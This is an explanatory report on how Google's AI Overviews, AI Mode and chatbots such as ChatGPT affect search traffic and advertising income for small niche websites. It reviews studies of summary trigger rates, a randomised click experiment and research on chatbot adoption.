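# Generative AI and the economics of small independent websites

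## How a niche website earns money and where AI answers enter

A niche website is a site on one narrow subject, such as bread baking, walking holidays or model railways, usually run by one person or a few people. Most are free to read and earn their money from advertising, and most of their visitors come from a search engine, in practice Google. Generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, affects this business in several ways. Google now shows machine-written answers on some of its results pages, many people ask a chatbot instead of searching, and anyone can fill a website with machine-written articles at very little cost.

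Studies define "small publisher" differently, which matters when their results disagree. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, uses the term for a site with 1,000 to 10,000 page views (page loads) a day.

### From a search to a payment

Suppose someone asks Google why a loaf came out flat. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has already fetched an article on flat loaves from a baking site and added it to Google's index. Google's software ranks that article against others that match the question, and if it ranks high enough, the person may click on it. A click on an unpaid result rather than an advertisement is called an organic click, and a visit that begins with a click on a search result is called a search referral. A search is called a zero-click search when the user doesn't click through to any outside website. Zero-click searches existed before AI answers. For years,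 people have found the weather or an exchange rate on the results page itself.

Once the article opens, advertisements load. Few hobby bakers can sell advertising space themselves, so many use an advertising manager such as Mediavine or Raptive, two American companies that work for independent sites. The manager supplies code that marks out the advertising slots on each page and offers each slot to many advertisers in an automated auction while the page loads. It collects the money, keeps a share and pays the rest to the site. Sites that don't meet either company's entry requirements can use simpler services, such as Google's AdSense.

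The usual measure of advertising income is RPM, the revenue per thousand page views. Some sources count per thousand visits instead, which gives a higher number for the same income because one visit often includes more than one page view.

When a visitor follows a link from the site to an online shop and buys a proving basket, the shop pays the site a commission, which is called affiliate income. Other visitors pay for a membership or buy the baker's recipe book. Readers who return by typing the address, by email, through an app or as members are the site's direct audience, whom it can reach without a search engine.

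### The income identity

The site's income is the sum of these streams:

income = (page views / 1,000) × RPM + affiliate income + reader payments

A hypothetical baking site has 100,000 page views a month and an RPM of $20 per 1,000 page views, so advertising brings in $2,000. Commissions add $500, and 100 members who each pay $3 a month add $300. The total is $2,800 a month, just over 70% of it from advertising. If the page views came from 80,000 visits, a source that counts by visits would report the same advertising income as $25 per 1,000 visits.

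The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain changes in a site's income, but any effect of AI on that income has to appear in one of its terms. The terms tend to move together, though at different speeds. When page views fall, fewer people see affiliate links, so commissions tend to fall at the same time. Reader payments can take longer to fall, since a member who found the site through Google two years ago may keep paying after visits from search have mostly stopped.

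The number of search referrals depends on how many searches people make on the subject, how often the site's page appears where they will see it, and how often they then click. A ranking update, which is a change in how Google orders its results, affects how often the page appears, and can leave a site with almost no visitors even without AI answers.

A loss of search ranking is easily mistaken for an effect of AI, as happened with Jake Boly, who reviews workout shoes. Wordtracker's *Google rolls out AI overviews for all US users*, which relays a Washington Post report, says the site's Google traffic fell 96% in a year. Google was meanwhile citing Boly's page in AI-written answers about shoes, and Wordtracker attributes the fall to people reading the summary and no longer visiting. But the fall appears to date from 2023, before Google showed such answers to the general public. Boly complained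 that the reviews were "good enough to scrape and summarize" but not good enough for the normal search results. That complaint describes two separate harms, unpaid use of the reviews and lost ranking, and neither involves readers who saw a summary and decided not to click.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

An AI Overview is the AI-written summary that Google places on some results pages, usually above the links. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes it as a snapshot of key information with links for further reading. The feature began in May 2023 as part of an opt-in experiment, and in March 2024 Google started testing it on some users who had not opted in, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. It launched in the US on 14 May 2024, when Google's head of Search announced it in *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024).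 Reid expected the summaries to reach hundreds of millions of people that week and over a billion by the end of the year, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*. They had 1.5 billion monthly users by early 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

Google's model writes these summaries using pages retrieved from the web as well as its training. It works alongside the ordinary ranking system and links to the pages it draws on. Google does not publish the rules for when a summary appears, so much of what outsiders know comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers' program submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google from a US location and recorded the results. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries, with a share of 64.7% for those phrased as questions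 and 9.5% for the rest.

The figure for questions is probably the better guide for a niche site. Trending queries are searches that surge on a given day, while a baking or travel site gets much of its traffic from questions people ask all year. However, the study did not sample the queries that bring readers to such sites, so the share of a baking site's searches that now carry a summary could differ from 64.7%.

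AI Mode is Google's conversational search page, which answers in text instead of listing results. Users can ask long questions with several parts and then follow up (THE Journal, *Google Rolls Out AI Mode in Search*, 2025). Testers had it from March 2025 (Engadget, *Google is rolling out AI Mode to everyone in the US*, 2025). The general US rollout began on 20 May 2025, when Reid (2025) presented it with other search features in *AI in Search*. Google extended it worldwide in October 2025. By July 2026, the company had combined AI Mode and AI Overviews into what Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described to investors as one seamless search experience. The difference still matters to site owners because an AI Overview appears above the familiar list of links, while in AI Mode a site is visible only if the answer links to it.

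Chatbots with web search, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app, do a similar job outside the results page. "Answer engine" is a convenient name for all of these services, since each uses web pages to answer questions in its own words.

The reach of AI answers has grown fast. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) gave figures for both of Google's AI search features in May, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) tracked the Gemini app through Alphabet's quarterly results. For ChatGPT, Graphite, a search marketing firm, cites a count from October 2025. The newest count comes from an OpenAI press briefing, reported by Bloomberg and relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

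| Service | Earlier position | Latest count | Source of latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 1.5 billion monthly users, early 2025 | over 2.5 billion monthly users, May 2026 | Pichai |
| AI Mode | US rollout, May 2025 | over 1 billion monthly users, July 2026 | Pichai |
| Gemini app | 650 million monthly users, third quarter of 2025 | over 1 billion monthly users, October 2026 | Rijo |
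| ChatGPT | over 800 million weekly users, October 2025 | over 1.2 billion weekly users, December 2026 | DoNews |

These are all the companies' own counts, and they measure different things. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one. People choose to open ChatGPT, whereas Google shows AI Overviews to people who only meant to run an ordinary search.

It is harder to say how much searching has moved to chatbots. OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's volume, according to Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. Fry counts a question as search-like if ChatGPT searches the web to answer it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, and the number looks high beside older ones. TechRadar's *Google should be worried* put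 Google at about 14 billion searches a day in 2025. A fifth of that is 2.8 billion, more than the roughly 2.5 billion prompts of every kind that ChatGPT received daily at the time. ChatGPT has perhaps 50% more users now. Even so, the claim can hold only if most prompts set off a web search, people ask a good deal more than they did, or OpenAI counts several searches for one question. Graphite, which measured search-related traffic, also put ChatGPT at 20% worldwide, but at only 12% in the United States.

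People do not seem to be searching less. Graphite found that total use of search engines and chatbots was 26% higher worldwide in 2025 than in 2024, and 16% higher in the United States, and that use of Google itself had not fallen. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Some of that growth may come from follow-up questions, which add to the number of queries without reflecting a new need for information. Still, if searches are increasing while a site's search referrals fall, the main cause must be that its pages appear less often or that people click on them less often.

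### Three channels from AI to a site's income

Site owners complain most about losing visits to AI answers. A reader with a question the site could answer gets the answer from an AI Overview, AI Mode or a chatbot instead, and doesn't visit the site. This reduces page views, and with them commissions and memberships. AI answers don't necessarily replace every visit, since some readers want more than a summary, but a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cut organic clicks by 38%. Google responds that its AI features now send websites billions of clicks a week, as Pichai told investors in July 2026. That figure is hard to interpret because Google handles nearly 100 billion searches a week, at the rate TechRadar reported in 2025, and has not published how many of them show an AI answer or how many clicks those searches would have produced without one.

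Rijo reports that Google plans to let AI agents make bookings and purchases inside Search. This may also put affiliate income at risk, because a purchase made entirely within Search does not pass through a reviewer's link, even if the reviewer's article helped the buyer choose.

When machine-written pages compete with a niche site, the reader still clicks on a search result, but it leads to another site. When an article costs almost nothing to produce, a single operator can publish thousands on the questions that the niche site depends on for traffic. The niche site's own pages then appear lower in the results or less often. This can happen even when the results page has no AI Overview, and in the site's traffic statistics it looks much like the effect of a ranking update.

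The remaining channel is use of a site's content without payment. Crawlers collect pages for the search index, for training AI models and for composing answers on the spot. Traditionally, a site let Google copy its pages and received visitors in return. An answer engine can use a page without sending any visitors. The identity has no term for machine reading, so this use earns the site nothing unless it brings a visit or a fee. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry display advertising, so many of the sites supplying the answers depend on visits that the answers may replace. They also found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, which means a site can supply material for an answer while having little chance of an ordinary click.

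Google is in an easier position because its advertisements still appear on pages with an AI Overview, sometimes above the summary. Xinhua reports that Google's revenue from Search and related products rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, to $63.35 billion.

### Human-voiced sites and what it means to keep an audience

Owners and commentators often suggest that sites with a recognisable person behind them will fare better than others. Testing this claim requires a definition. A human-voiced site has an identifiable author who writes from first-hand experience or personal judgement. A baker who reports what happened to forty loaves in one particular oven meets this definition, even if software corrects the spelling. Human authorship alone is not enough, since a freelancer who condenses ten existing articles on descaling a kettle into an eleventh adds no experience that a language model would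 lack.

Such a site can "survive" in three senses. It may keep its search visits, which depend on Google and on what searchers do when they see a summary. It may keep its returning readers, who come because they know the author. Or it may keep its income, which depends on both groups and on how much each visit earns.

A site can keep its returning readers and still lose much of its income. In the invented example, suppose the baking site loses half its page views, all of them from search, while RPM and commissions per page view stay the same. All its returning readers stay, and every member keeps paying. Its income still falls from $2,800 to $1,550 a month, because ads and commissions drop from $2,500 to $1,250 and the 100 members pay only $300 in total.

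## How an AI summary in search results reduces clicks

A site loses a visit to an AI Overview only after several steps. Google shows a summary for the query, picks pages to draw on, and places the summary somewhere on the results page. The searcher reads it and then clicks on something, searches again or leaves. Researchers have measured all of these steps, but on different sets of searches, which explains much of the disagreement between their figures.

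### Which searches bring up a summary

Xu and colleagues found that trending queries phrased as questions are far more likely than others to bring up a summary. They counted a query as a question if it began with one of fifteen words, such as "how", "what" or "is". A summary appeared for 84.3% of queries beginning with "how" and 73.4% of those beginning with "why", but for only 47.9% of those beginning with "who". Among queries that weren't questions, the share with a summary rose with length, from 3.4% for two words to 38.7% for six or more. A search such as "sourdough starter not rising after five days" therefore probably has a fair chance of bringing up a summary, though it would not have counted as a question.

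The overall share of 13.7% is low because of the kinds of queries that trend on Google. Just over half concerned sport, where 9.8% brought up a summary, and two-word queries, many of them presumably names, made up 41% of the total. Summaries appeared for 46.1% of queries on hobbies and leisure, 24.6% on food and drink, and 8.7% on travel and transport. Niche sites seem more likely to cover these topics, but the food figure is based on 289 queries and the travel figure on 265. Trending travel queries may also be more about disruptions such as delayed flights than about places to visit, so the low travel figure is weak evidence that summaries rarely appear for the searches that lead to travel blogs.

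Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, instead recorded the Google searches that several hundred Americans made for their own purposes on desktop computers in January and February 2026. About 42% of these searches triggered a summary. They counted a common question every time someone asked it, whereas Xu and colleagues' program gave each query the same weight regardless of how many people had typed it.

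The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had found a much lower share a year earlier. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of a US panel's searches in March 2025 produced a summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports a much higher share, 67%, which Agarwal and Sen attribute to its curated set of queries.

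| Searches | Period | Share with an AI Overview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US panel's own searches | March 2025 | 18% | Chapekis and colleagues |
| US desktop users' own searches | January and February 2026 | about 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Trending US queries | March and April 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending US queries phrased as questions | March and April 2026 | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |

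The rise from 18% to 42% is partly due to who took part, since Pew aimed for a representative sample and Agarwal and Sen accepted only active Chrome users. But summaries do seem to be spreading. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that the search data firm Ahrefs checked the results for 100 global brand names every week from July to September 2026, and that most of those searches showed a summary by the end. People who search for a brand's name usually want the brand's own site, so Google now also shows summaries for searches that don't ask a question.

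### Which pages Google cites

The median summary in Xu and colleagues' data has eight sources. Google spreads these citations more widely than its ordinary links. The 100 most cited sites received 57.1% of citations, while the 100 sites that appeared most often on the first page of results had 72.3% of the links there. More than half of the cited sites appeared in a summary only once in 40 days. Social and video platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit supplied 14.2% of citations, compared with 49.9% of first-page links. This looks favourable to small sites, although Xu and colleagues did not measure the size of the cited sites.

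Only 31.5% of the domains cited in Google's AI summaries were among the top five results for the same search, so even if a site ranks highly, Google may take the answer from another one. Studies disagree about whether Google picks better sources this way. Aral, Li and Zuo found that AI search cites fewer highly credible sources than traditional search and more sources of low credibility. Xu and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the citations with the average for the whole first page, but the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the citations. Their main measure of credibility rates news sites, so it is of little use for judging sites such as baking blogs.

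Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used a language model to check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims overall and 91.4% for hobbies and leisure. A reader who stops at the summary has therefore usually read something that the cited pages also say, but has no easy way to spot the exceptions.

### What Pew observed

Pew's study was the best-known evidence on clicks until 2026. The researchers tracked the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install monitoring software, and recorded 91,121 visits to Google results pages in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. When a page had a summary, they clicked on a source in it in about 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16%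 of visits to pages without one.

Google does not show summaries at random, and some searches that get one might not have led to a click anyway, such as a search for how many grams there are in an ounce. Chapekis and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the length and grammar of each query, whether it was a question, and each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary was present. But this kind of model can't adjust for what the person wanted to know, and the researchers say they cannot make causal claims.

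Another weakness was that the researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so they may sometimes have misjudged whether a person had seen a summary. Google rejected the findings, saying the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the trade publication PPC Land.

Search marketing firms' estimates vary widely and come from data with similar problems. PPC Land lists several. Ahrefs put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and at 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that the organic click rate on queries with summaries fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 across 42 client organisations. It also found that clicks on advertisements for the same queries fell by 68%, which suggests that something besides the summaries was changing.

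By contrast, Semrush, another search data firm, found that the zero-click rate for keywords with summaries fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. People may have become more willing to click as they got used to the feature. The mix of keywords may also have changed, because Google kept adding summaries to new kinds of search, including some where people click more.

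### The randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen avoided these problems by choosing at random who would see summaries. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and the researchers checked browsing histories to exclude people who rarely searched. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 took part, fewer than the target of about 1,500 in the registered study plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*.

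Each participant installed a browser extension for two weeks. The researchers assigned 396 people to a control group that used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension deleted any AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, over 95% said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were not sure.

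The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show a summary, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one. In the revised paper of June 2026, summaries reduced organic clicks by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. They raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%. The draft of April 2026 put the fall in clicks at 38%, the number that Xu and colleagues cite. The revision changes little else, and the draft gives the fuller set of averages:

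| April 2026 draft | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, where Google had a summary to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click share of those searches | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, where it had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click share of those searches | 50% | 47% |

In the last two rows, there was nothing for the extension to hide, so the two groups should have behaved alike. They differed only slightly, within the range of chance. This makes it unlikely that people in one group were simply more inclined to click.

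The table also helps with the objection to Pew's study. With summaries hidden, searches that would have had one produced almost as many clicks as other searches, an average of 0.61 per search compared with 0.66. Pew's finding that the click rate was 47% lower on pages with a summary therefore seems roughly right as an estimate of the effect, although the study's design couldn't establish the cause.

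Many searches end without a click for reasons other than AI summaries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 led to no click on an outside site. In the experiment, the figure was 60% across all searches in the control group and still 50% for people who saw no summaries.

The researchers found no change in clicks on advertisements, which stayed at about 0.02 per search on searches where Google had a summary to show. Advertising clicks were so rare in this sample that the researchers could have missed a small effect. People rated their overall satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 with or without summaries. Their ratings of the quality of the information and the ease of finding it also stayed the same.

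The study found no clear evidence that AI Overviews make up for lost clicks by making search more pleasant and so leading people to search more. Participants who stayed for the full two weeks made about 98 searches each, and hiding the summaries did not detectably change this number. That estimate is imprecise, but the study also measured total clicks per person, which include clicks from any additional searches. Searches that triggered a summary led to about 16 clicks per person in the control group and 23.5 in the group with summaries hidden. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slower change in habits.

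The loss was larger among people older than 37 and among those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools. Gender and race made no clear difference. The revised paper also sorts searches by purpose. Most niche sites depend on informational searches, in which someone wants to learn something. These made up 71% of the total, and the summaries reduced clicks on them by 0.26 per search. The researchers detected no effect on searches for a particular website or searches made to buy something, though they had fewer of these and the estimates are rough.

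### The top of the page

In the revised paper, more than 87% of AI Overviews appeared above all the organic results, and these caused almost all of the drop in clicks. In the April draft, people clicked 0.32 times per search when a summary was at the top and 0.60 times when the extension removed it. When the summary was further down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 times without it.

Google decides where each summary goes, and it may put them lower on searches where people plainly want to visit a website. That could explain the high click rate on those searches, so moving every summary down the page might not restore the clicks. To separate the effect of position from the effect of what people want, someone would have to vary the position at random.

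The first result lost the most clicks, receiving 0.23 per search when the summary was hidden and 0.12 when it appeared above the result. The second and third results lost 0.05 and 0.03 clicks per search, but their proportional losses were at least as large because they had far fewer clicks to begin with. A site still gains visits by moving from third place to first, but it gains fewer when a summary appears.

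*The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a blog post by the marketing software company On-Page.ai, reports that Google began showing some AI summaries already expanded in late August 2026. This layout might reduce clicks further, but no published experiment has tested it.

Citations in the summary make up for few of the lost clicks. In an article about their revised results, Agarwal and Sen put clicks on citations at about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with a summary, about eight cited pages split roughly three clicks per hundred searches. Pew's figures imply a similarly small share.

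Some sites do better. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of these features to find out how many clicks they had contributed. Google opened this opt-out to all sites on 31 August 2026, a change that *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examines. One site's estimate can't show how common such a result is. It also doesn't establish a net gain, since the site might have received more clicks in total if Google had shown no summaries to anyone. Opting out doesn't test that possibility, because the summary usually stays on the page and cites another site instead.

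### AI Mode

People whom the extension sent to AI Mode clicked on outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group, according to PPC Land's account of the revised paper. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out. Some removed the extension, and others installed a different one that made Google show a plain page of links. Even those who stayed rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower than the control group did on a five-point scale.

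If the people who most wanted to visit websites were the ones who dropped out, those who remained would click less than an average user, and the effect of AI Mode would look too large. The researchers also counted a whole conversation as a single search, however many questions it contained. This makes the effect look smaller, because clicks per search appear higher than they were.

In a second randomised experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. The experiment had 1,100 participants, and the paper appeared in August 2026; Lazuk (2026) summarises it in *Examining New Research*. Agarwal and Sen's draft reports a similar difference of ten points, over all searches, between people who saw summaries and people who didn't.

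Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that a week of using a version of Google with only AI Mode lowered the share of searches that led to a click to a website by 18.8 percentage points. Participants' trust and satisfaction fell, and the share who turned to a rival search engine rose by 11.2 points. However, the participants had not chosen AI Mode. People who open it by choice may be asking questions that would have produced few clicks on an ordinary results page, so the loss to websites per search could be smaller for them.

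### Whether the remaining clicks are worth more

Google disputes that fewer clicks per search leave websites worse off. It argues in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people use the AI answer for an overview and then click to learn more, which makes those clicks more valuable. It describes overall traffic to websites as "relatively stable", with some sites losing visits and others gaining them. Reid, Google's head of Search, has said that these visitors stay longer and are more inclined to buy, according to PPC Land.

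The visits that AI summaries prevented appear to have been about as engaged as the ones that remained. Agarwal and Sen compared people whose summaries were hidden with a control group. They found no meaningful difference in how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else on the page, or how long they stayed. If summaries mostly prevented quick visits to find one fact, hiding them would have brought those visits back and made the average visit shorter and shallower than in the control group.

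This counts against the claim about longer visits. The claim about buying is harder to judge, since neither the length of a visit nor the use of the back button shows whether someone bought a proving basket or signed up for a newsletter. An average could also hide a small group of eager buyers. But a site that loses 39.8% of its clicks needs each remaining visit to be worth about 66% more to make up the loss, and nothing in the participants' behaviour suggests a gain of that size.

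Google is well placed to settle the question. Agarwal and Sen pointed out in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the company must have run such tests internally. It has not published results that would allow a comparison. The claim of stable traffic does not contradict the experiment, since more searches can make up for fewer clicks per search.

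### The effect over all searches

The loss of 39.8% applies only to searches with a summary. To find the effect on clicks in general, those searches have to be averaged with the rest. Let *p* be the share of searches that trigger a summary. With the averages from the April draft, and 0.63 clicks on searches without a summary, clicks per search are:

with summaries: 0.38*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

without summaries: 0.61*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

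For *p* = 0.42, the share in Agarwal and Sen's panel, clicks fall from about 0.62 to 0.53 per search, a 16% drop. The figures in the June revision give the same percentage. The other rows below use trigger rates from Xu and colleagues.

| Kind of search | Share with a summary | Clicks per search without summaries | Clicks per search with summaries | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trending queries | 14% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 5% |
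| Desktop users' own searches | 42% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 16% |
| Questions | 65% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 24% |
| Questions beginning with "how" | 84% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 32% |

The row for desktop users is the most reliable because all its numbers come from the same people. Agarwal and Sen's direct comparison across all searches found a slightly larger fall of 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52, partly because the group without summaries clicked a little more on searches that the extension didn't touch. The Wikipedia study that Xu and colleagues cite used a different method and found a fall of about 15%. No one has measured how often people click on results when they search with a question, or how much a summary changes that, so the rows for questions assume the same click rate as for other searches and the average effect of a summary.

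These averages may not fit a given site. A baking site that answers "why is my loaf flat" depends on searches that very often trigger a summary, and a few sentences may be all the reader needs. Someone who wants to bake a loaf has more reason to open a recipe and keep it open. A site whose readers search for it by name may lose few clicks. Agarwal and Sen did not break down their results by website subject or size, so it isn't known whether small sites lose more than large ones.

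Their participants were also all Americans using desktop computers. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, the summary may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", so a site with mostly mobile readers could fare differently.

The percentages also compare searches with and without summaries during the same few weeks, so they don't predict how a site's visits will change from year to year.

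## What chatbots take from small sites and what they send back

When someone asks ChatGPT why a loaf came out flat, the question may never reach a search engine. A baking site then has no results page to appear on, and its owner sees only an apparent drop in searches for the subject. The chatbot may still link to the site, so the net effect depends on how many searches the chatbot replaces and how many visits it sends.

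### How people searched after adopting a chatbot

In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied the first year of chatbot use. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of software behind a chatbot.) They used records from Comscore, which tracks the desktop browsing of a panel of over a million Americans, and found 2,041 regular panel members who took up ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. To count as an adopter, a person had to use a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row.

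People who never took up a chatbot would have made a poor comparison group. Adopters made about 33 searches a week beforehand, while regular panel members as a whole made about 8. The researchers therefore compared people who had started using a chatbot with people who would start later. For those who started in week *g*, the estimated effect in a later week *t* is:

(change in weekly searches from week *g* − 1 to week *t* among people who started in week *g*) − (change over the same weeks among people who had not started by week *t*)

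If the first group goes from 33 searches a week to 25 while the second goes from 33 to 32, the estimated effect is a loss of seven searches a week. The researchers averaged such estimates over all the starting weeks and adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which indicate how active a person is online.

Adopters' searches rose by about 18 a week in the first three weeks, probably because people had to be at their computers to count as adopters. Searches showed no detectable change from week 3 to week 19. From week 20 on, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no fall to a fall of about 43%.

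Padilla and colleagues think people needed those months to learn which questions a chatbot answers well. The delay makes some other explanations less likely. Someone who starts a new job might take up a chatbot and change their search habits at the same time, but few events would lead someone to adopt a chatbot and not affect their searching until five months later. When the researchers assigned adoption dates at random as a check, the effect disappeared. However, everyone they could observe for at least 20 weeks had started by about June 2023, so the result describes early enthusiasts.

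Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by a third. Searches consisting only of a website's name did not fall detectably, so sites that people look up by name seem better protected from chatbots, as they are from AI Overviews.

### The fall in traffic to smaller websites

To see which websites lost traffic, Padilla and colleagues ranked about 4.5 million of them by traffic from the whole panel, then split the list into four parts with roughly equal traffic but very different numbers of sites. The table shows the change from week 20 onwards in the number of web addresses each adopter's browser loaded per week.

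| Part of the ranking | Number of sites | Loads before adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest quarter of traffic | 7 | 832 | +102 |
| Second quarter | 39 | 943 | −64 |
| Third quarter | 821 | 1,396 | +426 |
| Bottom quarter | 4,532,215 | 1,154 | −482 (−41.8%) |

Only the fall in the bottom quarter is statistically significant, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 78%. That group holds more than 99.9% of the sites, so it includes almost every niche website, along with small shops, company pages and other sites. The researchers also found no significant fall for the 500 busiest sites, but that estimate is too rough to rule out a loss of as much as a fifth.

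Search referrals are a better guide to what a niche site might lose, since one visit can involve many page loads. Padilla and colleagues also ranked sites by the number of referrals they received from search engines. For sites in the bottom quarter, visits from search fell by 20.6%, although this result is only weakly significant.

These percentages describe only adopters, who made up under 3% of the panel's regular users. Because adopters browsed more than average, they accounted for roughly 6% of the traffic to the bottom quarter of sites. A 41.8% fall in their visits would have reduced those sites' total traffic by less than 3%, which few owners would have noticed. Chatbots have far more users now, so the same change in habits would affect a much larger share of a site's readers.

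Education sites lost traffic, and so did Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers detected no fall for Reddit. They suggest that people go there for other people's experiences, which a chatbot can't easily replace. Reddit is also one of the largest sites on the web, and its size may have protected it, so smaller sites that offer personal experience may not fare as well. The study can't show whether good niche sites lost less than poor ones.

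Adopters also saw fewer ads on the sites they visited. Their weekly exposure to ads from networks the researchers could identify fell by 154, from an average of 212, but the estimate is so uncertain that it shows little more than the direction of the change. The fall was concentrated among the people who shopped online the most, whom advertisers usually pay more to reach.

Nearly all the chatbots in this study answered from their training data, without searching the web or linking to sources. Chatbots that search can answer questions about current prices or opening times, so they may replace more of people's own searches. They can also send some visitors to the sites they link to.

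### Chatbots that search the web

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses newer Comscore data, from October 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT during this period, first for subscribers and finally, on 5 February 2025, for people without an account. Among 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks and then declined. By weeks 20 to 30, they were about 39% below their earlier level.

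That is a larger fall than Padilla and colleagues found, but Shi and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused it. Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, perhaps often because they have a new project or are looking for a job, so their searching might have changed anyway.

The February change allowed a better test because OpenAI chose the date. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. The first group used ChatGPT more after ChatGPT gained web search. The estimated change in the group's conventional searches was zero, plus or minus nearly four a week.

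This average combines different results for light and heavy searchers. Households that had searched less than the median before February made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. The estimate for households that had searched more was a rise, but it was too imprecise to mean much. Heavy searchers may use Google largely to reach videos and discussions that a chatbot can't supply.

According to Shi and colleagues, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found a short-lived rise in searching after people adopted a chatbot, and suggests that chatbots and search can complement each other. The results are compatible if people search more while getting used to a chatbot and less several months later. They also fit the overall growth in Google searches, because some people's new searches can outnumber the ones that others have given up. A baking site gains nothing from that growth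 if the new searches are about other subjects.

### How many visits chatbots send

Chatbots lead users to other websites far less often than Google searches do. Shi and colleagues found at least one such visit in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Almost three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months.

The comparison isn't exact. A ChatGPT session can contain several questions, which gives it more chances to produce a visit, but many sessions, such as those spent drafting a letter, have nothing to do with finding a website. Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed, so they used the websites a household visited in the 15 minutes before and after as a clue to what it was doing. The gap was still about 33 percentage points when they compared sessions and searches with similar browsing around them.

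All chatbots together supplied less than 1% of publishers' referred page views, according to Chartbeat data reported in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, even though page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025.

SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collects monthly figures for 2026 from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites. ChatGPT's share of the referrals that Cloudflare counted rose from 0.18% in January to 0.90% in July, then fell to 0.41% in September and 0.17% in October. Google's share in October was 91%. Cloudflare's data covers many kinds of website and counts visits differently from Chartbeat's, so the two series don't form a single trend.

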